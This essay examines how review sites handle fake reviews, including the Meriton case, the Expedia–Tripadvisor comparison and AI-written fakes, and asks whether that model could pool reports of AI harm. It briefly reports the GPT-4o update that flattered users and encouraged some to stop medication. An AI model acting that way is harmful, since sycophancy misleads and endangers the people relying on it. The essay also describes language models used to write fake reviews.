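# Review sites as a model for pooling reports of AI harm, and the problem of fake reports

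## What a review site does, and what it would have to do for AI

A review site collects and publishes customers' judgments of businesses it does not own, usually with an average score. Tripadvisor covers hotels, restaurants and attractions, Yelp covers mostly restaurants and local services, and Trustpilot covers almost any kind of company. Readers can learn about other customers' experiences before they buy. The sites have to keep out reviews of stays and meals that never happened.

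Knowledge about AI failures is scattered. Users run into some failures, outside testers provoke others, and developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google find more in their own records. No widely used public site collects all of this knowledge. Review sites are one possible model for doing so, and their operators have two decades of experience with fake reviews.

### How a review site works

Tripadvisor is a convenient example because the company has described its procedures at length. It did so in a letter to the European Commission (Tripadvisor, 2025), in which it objected to the Italian government's proposed law to make reviewers of hotels and restaurants prove their identity and their purchase. The letter is advocacy, but it is specific about the site's rules.

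Anyone with first-hand experience of a business may post an anonymous review on Tripadvisor up to a year afterwards. Reviewers must certify that the experience was their own, but Tripadvisor's *Our Approach to Content Integrity* says the company doesn't seek outside confirmation. These are open reviews, which anyone with an account can post without proof of purchase. Sites accept verified reviews only from people they have matched to a booking or purchase, though the exact meaning of "verified" varies from site to site. The booking site Expedia uses verified reviews, and economists have compared its ratings with Tripadvisor's to see what effect the restriction has.

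Next, software screens every submission against hundreds of criteria, looking for problems such as hate speech, second-hand rumour and signs of fraud. Travellers submitted 31.1 million reviews in 2024. The software passed 87.8% of them, rejected 7.3% and sent 4.9% to human moderators, according to Tripadvisor's (2025) transparency report for that year. Moderators read 4.2 million reviews in total, about one in seven, because some came to their attention only after publication.

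The business can then reply publicly below the review, free of charge, and gets the last word. Owners did so more than 11 million times in 2024. They can also ask for a review to be removed, for instance by arguing that the reviewer never visited, but a denial alone is not enough. Tripadvisor received 244,000 disputes from owners and other members that year and took down 28% of the disputed reviews.

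Each reviewer scores a hotel from one to five, and the site publishes the hotel's average. The average of all scores submitted in 2024 was 4.42, so good and mediocre hotels are separated by fractions of a point. The ranking combines a hotel's score with its number of reviews and gives newer reviews more weight.

Review sites are free to readers. Much of their money comes from the businesses under review and from booking sites, and it affects what readers see. The British consumer organisation Which? reports in *Why you can't trust Tripadvisor's Top 10s* that Tripadvisor's default "Featured" lists take account of compensation from hotels and booking sites. Tripadvisor promises in its own policy that advertisers get no preferential treatment in its Traveler Ranking. Both statements can be true because these are different lists, but most visitors will see the default list first. A site for AI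 failures that relied on developers' money would face the same temptation to let its funders influence what readers see.

### Why a rating can discipline a seller

A hotel owner who skimps on cleaning saves money today. If future guests find out, the owner loses bookings, and if those bookings are worth more than the saving, it pays to clean. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, treat reputation in this way, as capital that a seller can either preserve or cash in. Put simply, a seller stays honest as long as

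G < V − V₀ + K,

where G is the one-off gain from cheating, V the value of future business under the present good name, V₀ the value of future business after starting again with a damaged or new name, and K the direct cost of starting again. A review site works on V − V₀. It makes a good name worth more and a bad one harder to hide.

The economist Michael Luca measured this effect for restaurants in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011). Better restaurants get both better reviews and more customers, so a correlation between ratings and revenue wouldn't show that ratings raise revenue. Luca instead used the fact that Yelp rounds the average rating it displays. Two restaurants with almost the same average can fall on either side of a rounding threshold and show different numbers of stars, so a jump in revenue at the threshold must come from the display. The data covered all Seattle restaurants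 from 2003 to 2009, according to Harvard Magazine's *HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business* (2011). One extra star raised revenue by 5 to 9%, or $50,000 to $90,000 a year for a restaurant with annual sales of $1 million. The effect came entirely from independent restaurants, because customers of chains already knew what to expect.

A review site needs many similar transactions, so that one customer's experience predicts the next one's. Luca found that diners responded more strongly to a rating with more reviews behind it. A review site also needs customers to be able to switch to a rival, because a bad score does little harm to a monopolist.

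Buyers must also be able to judge what they got. Chiara Farronato and Georgios Zervas tested this condition in *Consumer Reviews and Regulation* by comparing Yelp reviews with New York City's restaurant inspection records. Reviews were informative about problems that diners experience directly, which INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* lists as pests, spoiled food and food at the wrong temperature. They revealed little about the less visible hazards that inspectors look for. Restaurants that were more visible on review platforms also committed fewer violations of the kinds that reviews pick up.

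### The proposal for AI

The strongest form of the proposal is a public site, organised by product, where anyone can look up what has gone wrong with an AI system and everyone who knows something about it contributes what they know.

Users would contribute harm reports, which are statements by a user or bystander that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. People already write them in places meant for other purposes. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) found 800 reviews related to sexual harassment by the companion chatbot Replika among 154,315 of its reviews on Google Play, or roughly one in 190. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collected complaints from social media, including one from a user who said an AI tool had revealed access keys and internal web addresses, apparently from another customer's environment.

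Outside organisations would contribute safety evaluations, which are planned tests of an AI system for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. Developers run them too. For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), the American non-profit Common Sense Media tested xAI's chatbot Grok through its mobile app, its website and its account on the social network X, and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". It files the result under "Product Review", which is already close to the idea of a review site for AI.

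Developers would disclose the incidents and flaws they find in their own systems. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public collection, has an entry on New Orleans police officers who used banned facial-recognition software. A flaw is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that could lead to harm, whether or not it has yet. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered and agreed with users so much that it encouraged some to stop taking their medication. That tendency was a flaw, and any case in which a patient stopped their medication and fell ill as a result was an incident.

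*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how the GPT-4o episode ended. OpenAI had not caught the problem in advance. So many users complained on Twitter that the company noticed, withdrew the update after about a week and published an account of what had gone wrong. No formal reporting system was involved, and a less entertaining failure might have gone unnoticed.

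Pooling reports is useful because users, evaluators and developers each have information the others lack. Users meet situations that no tester thought of, but they seldom know why the system failed. Evaluators can repeat a failure under controlled conditions once they know where to look. Developers have the logs and know which version of a model was running. Pooling across companies is useful too, because flaws are often "transferable", as Ruth Appel, a researcher at Stanford, explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*. A flaw in one system may turn up in others with similar training. Yet the organisations that receive reports do not pass them on by default, according to a survey of reporting channels in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Appel and her co-authors want a Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' efforts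 to fix them. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) gives a practical reason for one: models are built into so many products, often without the public's knowledge, that nobody can easily list every company that ought to hear of a flaw.

These researchers took their models from vaccine monitoring, aviation and software security. The comparison with review sites is largely an analogy drawn from existing practice, though at least one person has proposed it outright. Gangadhar Vathare launched *GuardianX* after an AI app gave a friend dangerous health advice. The site, whose slogan is "We review restaurants. Why not AI?", offers user reviews, harm reports and a single safety score for each app. Its Product Hunt page showed three followers in launch week, so it illustrates the idea but provides no evidence about whether it works.

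AI systems only partly meet the conditions for reputational discipline. People have many conversations with chatbots, but one product name can cover several models and settings, and the developer can change the model overnight, as OpenAI did. Many users also can't judge the answers they get. Someone who asks for medical advice usually does so because they lack the knowledge to assess it. A user who picks a chatbot can switch to a rival, but not everyone affected by an AI system can. One of the complaints in *Move Fast and Mend Things* came from a patient whose clinic uses AI to take notes during visits, and who would have to change doctors to avoid it. Given Luca's result for chains, a public rating would probably matter less to ChatGPT, which is a household name, than to a small company's app.

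The K in the inequality also matters. OpenAI cannot easily drop its name, but the anonymous owner of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks and takes payments by itself, can. A review system for such agents has been running since January 2026 under a blockchain standard called ERC-8004. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined its first months on three blockchains, with more than 150,000 pieces of feedback. Any account except those of the agent's owner and operators may post a score without evidence of having used the agent, and at least 98.7% of the feedback on each chain included no such evidence. Depending on the chain, between 59% and 91% of reviewers belonged to groups whose funds traced back to a common source. Shared funding alone does not prove collusion, but the largest groups also moved from agent to agent posting the same scores and labels.

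Xiong and colleagues also worked out how many fake ratings it takes to move an average. With n existing ratings that average m, a target of t and a maximum rating of M, a forger needs

k = n(t − m) / (M − t)

top ratings, rounded up. For the typical agent one was enough to reach 90 out of 100, at a cost of between a quarter of a cent and six cents. The arithmetic holds for hotels. A hotel with 20 ratings that average 3.9 needs eight false five-point ratings to reach 4.2, and a hotel with 2,000 needs 750. Whether eight ratings are cheap or dear depends on who may post.

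### Four checks

A site that receives a report from a stranger can try to check whether the reporter is a real and distinct person, whether they used the system, whether the event happened, and whether the system caused the harm. A hotel stay shows how much a booking record helps with these four checks.

The purchase record almost always settles whether the reviewer used the hotel. Tripadvisor's letter lists the exceptions: businesses that issue receipts for visits nobody made, hosts who delete the evidence of a stay to block a bad review, and guests whose companion paid the bill. The company was arguing against compulsory proof of purchase, so it had reason to stress these exceptions, but all of them are plausible. The record also helps to show that the reviewer is a real and distinct person, since inventing fifty guests means paying for fifty rooms, although an owner who books rooms in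 their own hotel pays much less.

The record is of little use beyond that. Tripadvisor gives the example of a traveller who writes that the lifeguard at a hotel pool was distracted, which the hotel denies. The booking shows that the traveller stayed at the hotel, but not whether the lifeguard was distracted. Cause is even harder to establish. A guest who falls ill after dinner may blame the kitchen when a sandwich at the airport caused the illness. That would be an honest mistake, but it can look identical to a false report, which is one that its author knows to be untrue or did not base on any experience, such as a competitor's invented food poisoning.

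Review sites can work despite this because most reviews concern comfort and service, which guests can judge best, and because a few wrong scores among hundreds barely change the average. Reports of harm can't be averaged in the same way, because a single true report of a gas leak matters more than 500 pleasant stays, and an invented report can ruin a business.

The user who may have received another customer's access keys shows why reports about AI are difficult to verify. Account records could show that this person used the tool, and a transcript, the record of what a user typed and what the AI system answered or did, could show that the keys appeared on the screen. But language models also make up plausible strings of characters, and only the developer or the keys' owner could tell whether these were real. Travel sites, complaint databases, AI rankings and bug bounties all face the same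 questions about reports from strangers. Have any of them found a way to establish what happened and what caused it? Where that is impossible, can they still use the reports without letting forgers manipulate the results?

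## Expedia and Tripadvisor: what checking the stay achieved

A site that sells hotel rooms has a record of who booked which room, and Booking.com and Expedia use that record to decide who may write a review. Comparing Expedia's reviews with Tripadvisor's, which anyone can write, gives an idea of how much difference the booking record makes.

### From booking to review

Booking.com's *Content guidelines* allow reviews only from customers who booked through the site. After checkout, Booking.com emails guests an invitation, and they have 90 days to complete the review, according to Holidu's *How does Booking.com calculate the review score?*. The only compulsory question is an overall score from 1 to 10. Reviews must be approved before they appear, according to Booking.com's *Review API self assessment tutorial*, and guests can no longer post anonymously except through some outdated versions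 of the app. In the early 2010s, Expedia similarly required reviewers to log in and to have booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months.

A Booking.com guest who arrives but leaves early can still write a review, but the site sends no questionnaire for a reservation cancelled before check-in. This stops people from booking a refundable room, cancelling it and posting a review for free. It also excludes guests who cancel for a good reason, such as a host demanding extra money in advance.

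However, the site has no direct way to check whether a guest arrived. In *Hotel Reviews by Guests Who never Stayed at The Hotel*, an undated thread on Booking.com's forum for hosts, one hotelier complains of a score of 2.0 from a guest marked as a no-show. Another, whose usual score is 8.5, reports a 3 from a no-show. These are only the hoteliers' accounts. But if Booking.com deleted the reviews of everyone a hotel marked as a no-show, any hotel could remove an unhappy guest's review by falsely marking the guest as one.

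A booking record can also allow people who never got a room to leave a review. Which?'s *Warning of Booking.com holiday home 'scams'* describes a London listing that 10 of its 11 reviewers had given one out of ten, most of them calling it a scam or saying they had been unable to stay. But by default Booking.com sorted reviews by what it called relevance, which put the only ten out of ten first.

### The same hotels on two sites

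Fake reviews are hard to count directly because a well-made one looks real. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) instead compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, where posting a fake required a booking, and on Tripadvisor, where it required only an email address. If hotels were posting fake reviews on Tripadvisor, reviews on the two sites should differ most for the hotels whose owners or neighbours had most to gain.

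In October 2011 the three economists collected reviews of hotels in the 25th to 75th largest American cities. These cities were big enough to have many hotels, but not so dense that it was hard to tell which hotels competed with each other. They left out Las Vegas, where people review a hotel's casino without having stayed the night. After adding industry data on who owned and managed each hotel, they had 2,931 hotels with reviews on both sites.

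| Average per hotel | Tripadvisor | Expedia |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviews | 120 | 42 |
| Rating out of five | 3.52 | 3.95 |
| Share of one- and two-star reviews | 25% | 15% |
| Share of five-star reviews | 31% | 44% |

Tripadvisor's reviewers were harsher than Expedia's, but this is weak evidence of fakes because the two sites may have attracted different people. The economists therefore needed a second comparison, between hotels with strong reasons to cheat and hotels with weak ones.

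They expected small, independent owners to cheat most. A fake five-star review helps only the hotel it describes, but the damage from getting caught spreads to everything the owner runs. Archon Hospitality, for example, owned 41 hotels in the sample under various brand names, so getting caught faking a review for one could have hurt all 41. After an executive at the Clare Inn in Ireland solicited positive reviews, Tripadvisor put a red warning badge on the hotel's page and removed reviews from other hotels in the same group, although they didn't share a brand. Chains also discourage their franchisees from cheating, because a scandal at one hotel hurts the brand. Finally, an owner who runs their own hotel keeps the profit from a successful fake, whereas an employee of a large company would take the risk for little reward.

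Most hotels in the big American chains are franchises, and the owner may be one person with one hotel or a company with dozens. Guests can see the brand but can hardly ever tell who owns the hotel.

Mayzlin and her co-authors put the reasoning into a small model of two competing hotels. The amount of faking that pays best for a hotel is

e(self) = p / (2δt) and e(rival) = p / (2γt),

where e(self) is the effort it puts into praising itself and e(rival) the effort it puts into smearing its competitor. The room price is p, and t measures how strongly travellers prefer one of the two hotels for reasons unrelated to quality, such as location. The damage from getting caught is δ for self-praise and γ for smears. If the damage doubles, the faking halves. Travellers in the model know how much faking to expect and discount it perfectly, so nobody is fooled. The hotels fake anyway, because one that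 abstained would look terrible after the discount.

For each real hotel, the economists subtracted the share of bad reviews on Expedia from the share on Tripadvisor, and did the same for five-star reviews. They then tested whether these gaps depended on the hotel's owner, on whether another hotel stood within half a kilometre, and on who owned that neighbour, while allowing for differences in city, age, price class and type of location. If Tripadvisor users were just harsher, the gap in bad reviews would be wider for every hotel, regardless of its owner or neighbours.

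The gap in one- and two-star reviews was 3.0 percentage points wider for hotels with a neighbour. It was another 1.7 points wider if the neighbour was independent, though this estimate was statistically weak, and 2.5 points narrower if the neighbour's owner had several hotels. A hotel next to a small owner's independent hotel therefore had a gap 4.7 points wider than an isolated hotel. On an average Tripadvisor page with 120 reviews, 30 of them bad, that is about six extra bad reviews.

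Self-praise also followed the expected pattern. The five-star gap was 2.4 points higher for independent hotels than for chain hotels, and 3.1 points lower for hotels whose owners had several properties. The difference between the two extremes was about seven five-star reviews per hotel, against an average of 37. A hotel's own ownership had no detectable effect on its bad reviews, and its neighbours had no detectable effect on its good ones. These results are what we would expect if hotels praise themselves and smear their competitors.

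The evidence that hotels smear their competitors is stronger than the evidence that they post fake praise for themselves. Tripadvisor's users may like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which would produce extra five-star reviews even if none were fake. The effects of a hotel's own brand and ownership shrank by about half once the economists accounted for its other characteristics, so characteristics they couldn't measure might explain some of the rest. It is much harder to see why Tripadvisor users in particular would dislike a Fairfield Inn because the owner of the Days Inn next door has only one hotel. When the economists replaced Expedia with Orbitz, another booking site, the results were similar, though some were smaller.

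The study doesn't show how many fakes Tripadvisor had in total. The figures of six and seven are differences between kinds of hotel, so if every hotel had bought ten fakes, the method would have missed them all. The study also didn't measure whether the extra reviews changed anyone's booking. It counted stars and ignored the text, so it treated an invented bedbug infestation the same as a complaint about breakfast, though the invented infestation is the greater worry for a system that collects reports of harm.

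The authors concluded that checking the booking limits fakes but also greatly reduces the number of reviews. The average hotel had nearly three times as many reviews on Tripadvisor as on Expedia. Some of that gap would exist anyway, since people visit Tripadvisor for its reviews. But Expedia's rule also excluded everyone who had booked by phone, through a rival site or with the hotel itself. Orbitz tried a compromise by accepting both verified and unverified reviews and labeling them. This may discourage unverified reviewers, and the site still has to decide whether to count their reviews in the average.

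A forger also needs fewer fakes when a hotel has fewer real reviews. By Xiong and colleagues' formula, raising a hotel's rating from 3.9 to 4.2 takes 45 fake five-star reviews if it has 120 real ones, but only 16 if it has 42. Verification that cuts real reviews from 120 to 42 therefore has to make each fake almost three times as expensive before the forger's total cost rises.

### What a fake costs

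Fake reviews for open sites were cheap. Mayzlin and colleagues found people on the marketplace Fiverr offering to write hotel reviews, positive or negative, for $5. On a booking site, a forger must also book a room, so the cost depends on who owns the hotel.

Let P be the room price and c the site's commission rate. Someone who wants to post a fake bad review of a rival has to pay P, most of which goes to the rival. An owner who books a room in their own hotel to praise it gets P(1 − c) back, and loses only the commission, cP, if the room would otherwise have stood empty. On a full night, the fake booking also displaces a paying guest, so the owner loses P in total, the same amount it takes to smear a rival.

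Commissions vary, but this example assumes 15%. With a $150 room, a hotel would pay $22.50 to post a fake positive review of itself and $150 to post a fake negative review of a competitor. The table combines these costs with the average number of reviews on each site in 2011 and assumes that every review counts equally.

| Aim | Open site, 120 reviews | Booking site, 42 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Raise own average from 3.9 to 4.2 | 45 fakes at $5 = $225 | 16 fakes at $22.50 = $360 |
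| Lower a rival's average from 4.2 to 3.9 | 13 fakes at $5 = $65 | 5 fakes at $150 = $750 |

On these figures, the booking requirement makes a fake negative review of another hotel more than eleven times as expensive, but raises the cost of a fake positive review of one's own by only 60%. The $5 price is more than a decade old, and a different commission would change the figures, but the imbalance would remain because owners recover most of what they spend on a booking only when the hotel is their own.

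Besides adding expense, requiring a booking raises the risk of public exposure, because the site sees a payment card. Mayzlin and her co-authors thought this risk was the main deterrent to faking reviews. An owner posing as sixteen guests would need sixteen plausible identities, though one with willing relatives could still manage it.

The imbalance is partly good news for reports of harm, because a booking requirement makes a competitor's invented accusation the most expensive kind of fake. But the protection comes from the price of the room, and an account with an AI chatbot may be free.

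### How Meriton kept complaints out

Meriton, an Australian company that lets serviced apartments, found a way to improve its Tripadvisor reviews without writing any itself. It used Review Express, a Tripadvisor service that emails a hotel's recent guests to invite reviews. Tripadvisor doesn't have the bookings, so it relies on the hotel to supply the guests' email addresses. The resulting reviews are labelled as collected in partnership with the hotel.

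Hotels that regularly use Tripadvisor's invitation service receive 28 to 33% more reviews, according to the company's figures in *Meriton to pay $3 million for misleading consumers on TripAdvisor*, a statement by Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC. The increase at Meriton's apartment buildings was larger, from an average of 23 reviews a month before it joined to 55 afterwards, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Meriton Property Services Pty Ltd* (2017). Invited reviews also tend to be more favourable. Edward Malthouse, a marketing professor who testified for the regulator, explained that dissatisfied customers are more willing to find a review site and create an account, while an emailed link also attracts people who were reasonably content. The same effect may account for some of Expedia's higher ratings.

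Tripadvisor told hotels to invite reviews from every guest who agreed to receive email, and treated selective invitations as fraud. From November 2014 to October 2015, Meriton Serviced Apartments systematically chose which guests would be invited. When a guest complained, staff typed "MSA" in front of the guest's email address so that Tripadvisor's invitation never arrived. When a problem affected a whole building, Meriton held back the addresses of everyone who had stayed there at the time.

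This was company policy. From January 2015 the written checkout procedure required staff to ask guests whether they had enjoyed their stay, give a Tripadvisor card to those who had, and mask the addresses of those who had not. The form warned that staff who didn't follow it could be disciplined. One manager wanted addresses masked for "even the smallest issues", and another employee reminded hotels to mask them even when the guest's problem had been solved. In the nine months from April 2015, Meriton masked 14,584 addresses, the overwhelming majority belonging to guests who had complained.

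Managers asked head office to withhold the email addresses of a building's guests about once a week, and head office usually agreed. Most of the incidents behind these requests were nuisances such as broken lifts or a lack of hot water. On 10 August 2015, a maintenance worker in the Pitt Street building in Sydney damaged a gas line, and gas escaped onto the 42nd floor. The hotel evacuated the floor and the fire brigade came. The manager asked Meriton to withhold that day's addresses "just in case we get negative feedback", and it withheld the addresses of guests who left that day or the next.

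Tripadvisor wrote to Meriton in October 2015 about suspicious patterns in the addresses. By then Meriton had new booking software with a field called "TA Mask", which left a guest off the list without altering the address, so the addresses Tripadvisor received no longer contained odd letters. Meriton's managers suspected that a current or former employee had revealed the practice. The company told the public that masking was for extreme cases and that some staff might have misused it. Its operations manager later agreed in court that this account was "utterly misleading".

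Meriton admitted the practices but denied they had any effect. Its expert witness looked at 72 unprompted reviews from around the time of four breakdowns. Only three gave one or two stars, and none of those mentioned the breakdowns. The judge pointed out that the expert had ignored three-star reviews, which Meriton itself considered negative, and had kept poor records. The finding also counts against Meriton, because if guests seldom write about a breakdown unless someone asks them, withholding the invitation is an effective way to keep breakdowns out of the reviews.

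The Federal Court of Australia found that Meriton had reduced the number of negative reviews and increased the proportion of favourable ones. In some cases this affected a building's ranking, but the court did not find that it changed the average ratings. Tripadvisor shows recent reviews first, so this most hurt people who wanted to know about recent problems, which they could not have guessed from the score.

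Every review that Meriton let through could have passed all four checks, because the checks apply only to submitted reviews and Meriton's method was to prevent reviews from being submitted. It could not do this on Booking.com, which sends its own review invitations and took 138,977 of Meriton's roughly 306,000 reservations in 2015. A verified channel is protected only if the reviewed party doesn't control the list of customers. A site for reporting AI failures would have trouble meeting that condition, because the developer of an AI system normally controls the list of its users.

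In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Meriton Property Services Pty Ltd* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia set the penalty at A$3 million. The regulator had asked for A$20 million and Meriton had proposed at most A$440,000. The judge counted one breach for each of 13 properties, which made the maximum A$14.3 million. The penalty was roughly 1.2% of the approximately A$243 million those properties had taken in during the 11 months in question. The judge also banned Meriton from filtering addresses for three years and ordered a compliance programme. He refused to make the company publish a corrective notice, partly because newer reviews had by then pushed the affected ones down the page.

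## Tripadvisor and Trustpilot: finding fakes when anyone can post

Tripadvisor and Trustpilot let anyone post a review, so they have to find the fakes among those they receive. Each company catches millions a year, but these totals don't show how many fakes the filters miss or how many honest reviews they remove. For reports of harm, removing honest ones could be the worse error.

### From submission to penalty

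Tripadvisor's screening software relies increasingly on how a reviewer posts and less on the text of the review, Becky Foley, the company's head of trust and safety, explained in NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*. The software looks for sudden spikes in submissions and for attempts to hide an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. It also uses behavioural biometrics, measurements of habits such as how a person types or moves a mouse. Trustpilot's system similarly weighs hundreds of data points and looks for unusual or coordinated activity, according to *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026).

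Most of these clues help with the first of the four checks, whether the reviewer is a real and distinct person. They don't help to show whether the reviewer's complaint is true, for example that the sheets were dirty.

Cases the software can't decide go to people. Trustpilot has about 200 specialists for this work. Tripadvisor also runs stings, where its investigators pose as fake-review brokers. When a recruit posts a first paid review, the investigators learn hundreds of details about how the recruit operates and use the pattern to find that person's earlier reviews.

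When readers or businesses disputed a review in 2024, Tripadvisor dealt with more than 80% of the cases within a day. It left most of those reviews in place, so a hotel's accusation is weak evidence that a review is fake.

A business caught using fake reviews usually stays on the site. Tripadvisor lowers its ranking for a year and gives repeat offenders a red warning badge. In 2024 it also gave warnings to about 9,000 businesses for rewarding customers or staff for reviews. Trustpilot puts warnings on company profiles. It had 10,338 active warnings in 2025, 20% more than the year before, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). A few forgers have faced criminal charges. In 2018 a court in Lecce, Italy, convicted the operator of PromoSalento, which sold fake reviews, in a case Tripadvisor helped bring.

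### What the totals count

Tripadvisor identified 2.7 million fraudulent reviews in 2024, a little under 9% of the 31.1 million submitted, though NBC DFW puts the share at around 8%. Owners, employees and other people connected with a business posted 54% of the fakes to improve its rating. Another 39% were what Tripadvisor calls member fraud, and 4.8% were paid reviews. The remaining 2% or so were vandalism, the category for malicious attacks.

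The small share of vandalism is surprising, because the comparison of Tripadvisor with Expedia found the clearest signs of cheating in hotels' attacks on their neighbours. Such attacks may have become rarer since 2011, or they may be harder to catch than self-praise.

Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, up from 4.5 million in 2024, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). That is 11% of the 70 million reviews that people submitted in 2025. Earlier in 2026, Trustpilot (2026) had said that the 7.8 million "included 9%" of the year's submissions. Both percentages can be right, because 9% of 70 million is 6.3 million, and the other 1.5 million may have been older reviews that the company removed in 2025.

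Software made 91% of Trustpilot's removals. That figure leaves out fakes that neither the software nor the staff noticed, so it doesn't measure the share of all fakes that the software catches.

A rising total is also hard to interpret. Tripadvisor caught more than twice as many fakes in 2024 as in 2022, and Foley attributed the increase mainly to better detection and partly to a stricter policy on rewards for reviews. Tripadvisor counts a review as fake if its author is "knowingly submitting biased or non-firsthand content" to manipulate a property's reputation, so the total includes more than invented stays. The company removed 360,000 reviews that it linked to schemes in which businesses reward staff for good reviews, and some of those reviewers may well have been real customers.

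The number of missed fakes depends on a catch rate that nobody knows. If C is the number caught and r the share of all fakes that the site catches, then the number missed is

C / r − C.

Counts of removed reviews don't show how common fakes are. Tripadvisor caught 2.7 million, which would mean that 300,000 got through if it caught 90% of fakes, or 2.7 million if it caught 50%. *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012) remarked that empirical studies of how common fakes are had "remained elusive".

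In 2019, Which? tried to find fakes that Tripadvisor had missed, working from outside the company. Trevor Baker's *Fake TripAdvisor reviews push 'world's best' hotels up the rankings* describes how it compared the people who gave five stars with those who gave three in almost 250,000 hotel reviews. At two of Tripadvisor's top ten hotels in Las Vegas, people who had never reviewed anything else wrote 48% and 41% of the five-star reviews. Two British Travelodges had similar figures, and far fewer of their three-star reviews came from such people. A first review can be honest, but it is hard to see why first-time reviewers would favour five stars so much more than other reviewers do.

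Which? reported the 15 most suspicious hotels to Tripadvisor, which admitted it had caught 14 of them with suspect reviews in the previous year. It had penalised six and given two a red badge, but none of them carried a warning when Which? looked. Shortly after hearing from Which?, Tripadvisor removed 730 five-star reviews from a hotel it had ranked best in Jordan. The company still said the analysis showed "a flawed understanding of fake review patterns" and rested on too many assumptions and too little data.

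The 14 matches are good evidence that the method could identify cheats, and the 730 removals suggest that Tripadvisor's own screening had missed a lot at a prominent hotel. But Which? had selected the most blatant cases, so its results can't give an overall rate of missed fakes.

In a later investigation, Which? bought reviews itself, so it knew they were fake. In *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*, Hannah Walsh describes how Which? invented a business, Gold Lion Labs, and hired a broker to promote it. Within three weeks the business had 19 five-star reviews on Trustpilot and a score of 4.6, compared with an average of 3.6 for its category. Two of the reviewers gave it five stars but wrote in French that the company and its reviews were fake.

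### Telling fake text from real

Researchers once had good reason to hope that they could detect fake reviews from their wording. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues paid 400 people a dollar each to write a fake five-star review of one of 20 Chicago hotels. The writers had to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss had asked for the review. The researchers then mixed the fakes with 400 five-star Tripadvisor reviews that they took to be genuine.

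Three students each judged 160 of these reviews and got between 53% and 62% right, when guessing would have given 50%. They were too trusting, and one of them labelled fewer than 12% of the reviews as fake, although half were. A program that used the frequencies of words and short phrases, along with psychological categories of vocabulary, got nearly 90% right. The fakes read more like imaginative writing, and their writers seemed to have trouble with spatial detail, probably because they had never seen the rooms.

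The program had an easier task than a review site does. The researchers trained and tested it on fake reviews that were all positive and all written by the same kind of hired amateur. They also dropped 1,607 Tripadvisor reviews by first-time authors, because such reviews are more likely to be fake. This was a sensible way to clean the data, but it left the program with no examples of how honest newcomers write.

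Language models have made fake reviews much harder to spot. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 reviews of home and kitchen products, telling it to vary the length, keep a casual tone and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. They mixed these with 25 real Amazon reviews and showed them to 300 British adults, who correctly judged whether a review was real or fake 50.8% of the time. Language models did no better at the same task. People were suspicious of praise and readily believed fake complaints, while the models tended to classify most reviews as real.

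Judges' difficulty in spotting fake complaints matters most for harm reports, and it may be new. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) reports that when humans wrote the fakes, judges did slightly better on negative reviews than on positive ones, 61% against 57%. But the experiments differed in other ways too, and 50 reviews of kitchen goods are a small sample.

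Commercial forgers have adopted the same methods. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports on an operation in Singapore that supplied fake reviews to about 100 businesses, including funeral directors and hair salons. Its owner used AI to vary the style, add local details and introduce slight imperfections. A dashboard took material from a client's real four- and five-star Google reviews, and some fakes began with doubts and then described a pleasant surprise. People recruited through Telegram posted the reviews for money, so a search for one person behind many accounts would find little. The operation also offered to replace reviews that the sites deleted, up to 30% of the order.

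Specialised detectors do better than people if the forger uses a model the detector was trained on. Some of the clearest recent tests used referees' reports on scientific papers, though these reports are far longer than customer reviews. *Sem-Detect* (2026) caught 91% of AI-written reports when it had trained on the same models and prompts, 67% when the models were unfamiliar, and 65% when the prompts were unfamiliar too. *PeerReveal* (November 2026) did better. It recognised all 35 reports by two AI reviewing agents, while every other detector missed most of the reports from one of the agents. But its score fell by 6 to 9 points in subject areas it had not trained on.

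The average Trustpilot review is 33 words long, which gives a detector much less text to analyze. Training data also go out of date. *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection* (2026) describes a collection of 40,000 Amazon reviews, half of them fakes generated by ULMFiT and GPT-2, which are now years old.

Lerman and colleagues avoided the problem of recognising AI text by looking at what happened when AI improved. One of them, Yaniv Dover, had also worked on the Expedia comparison, and the method is similar. They took 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 and picked ten dates on which OpenAI cut its prices or released a cheaper or better model. For the seven days before and after each date they compared reviews that Trustpilot labels as verified with reviews that it doesn't. The effect they were looking for is

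(unverified after − unverified before) − (verified after − verified before).

This calculation cancels out anything that affects both kinds of review equally, such as a busy shopping week. After that adjustment, ratings in the unverified reviews still fell by 0.017 stars. Their share of one-star ratings rose by 0.34 percentage points, and their share of five-star ratings fell by 0.46 points. The change came from new models rather than price cuts, and reviews also arrived in short bursts after a new model appeared.

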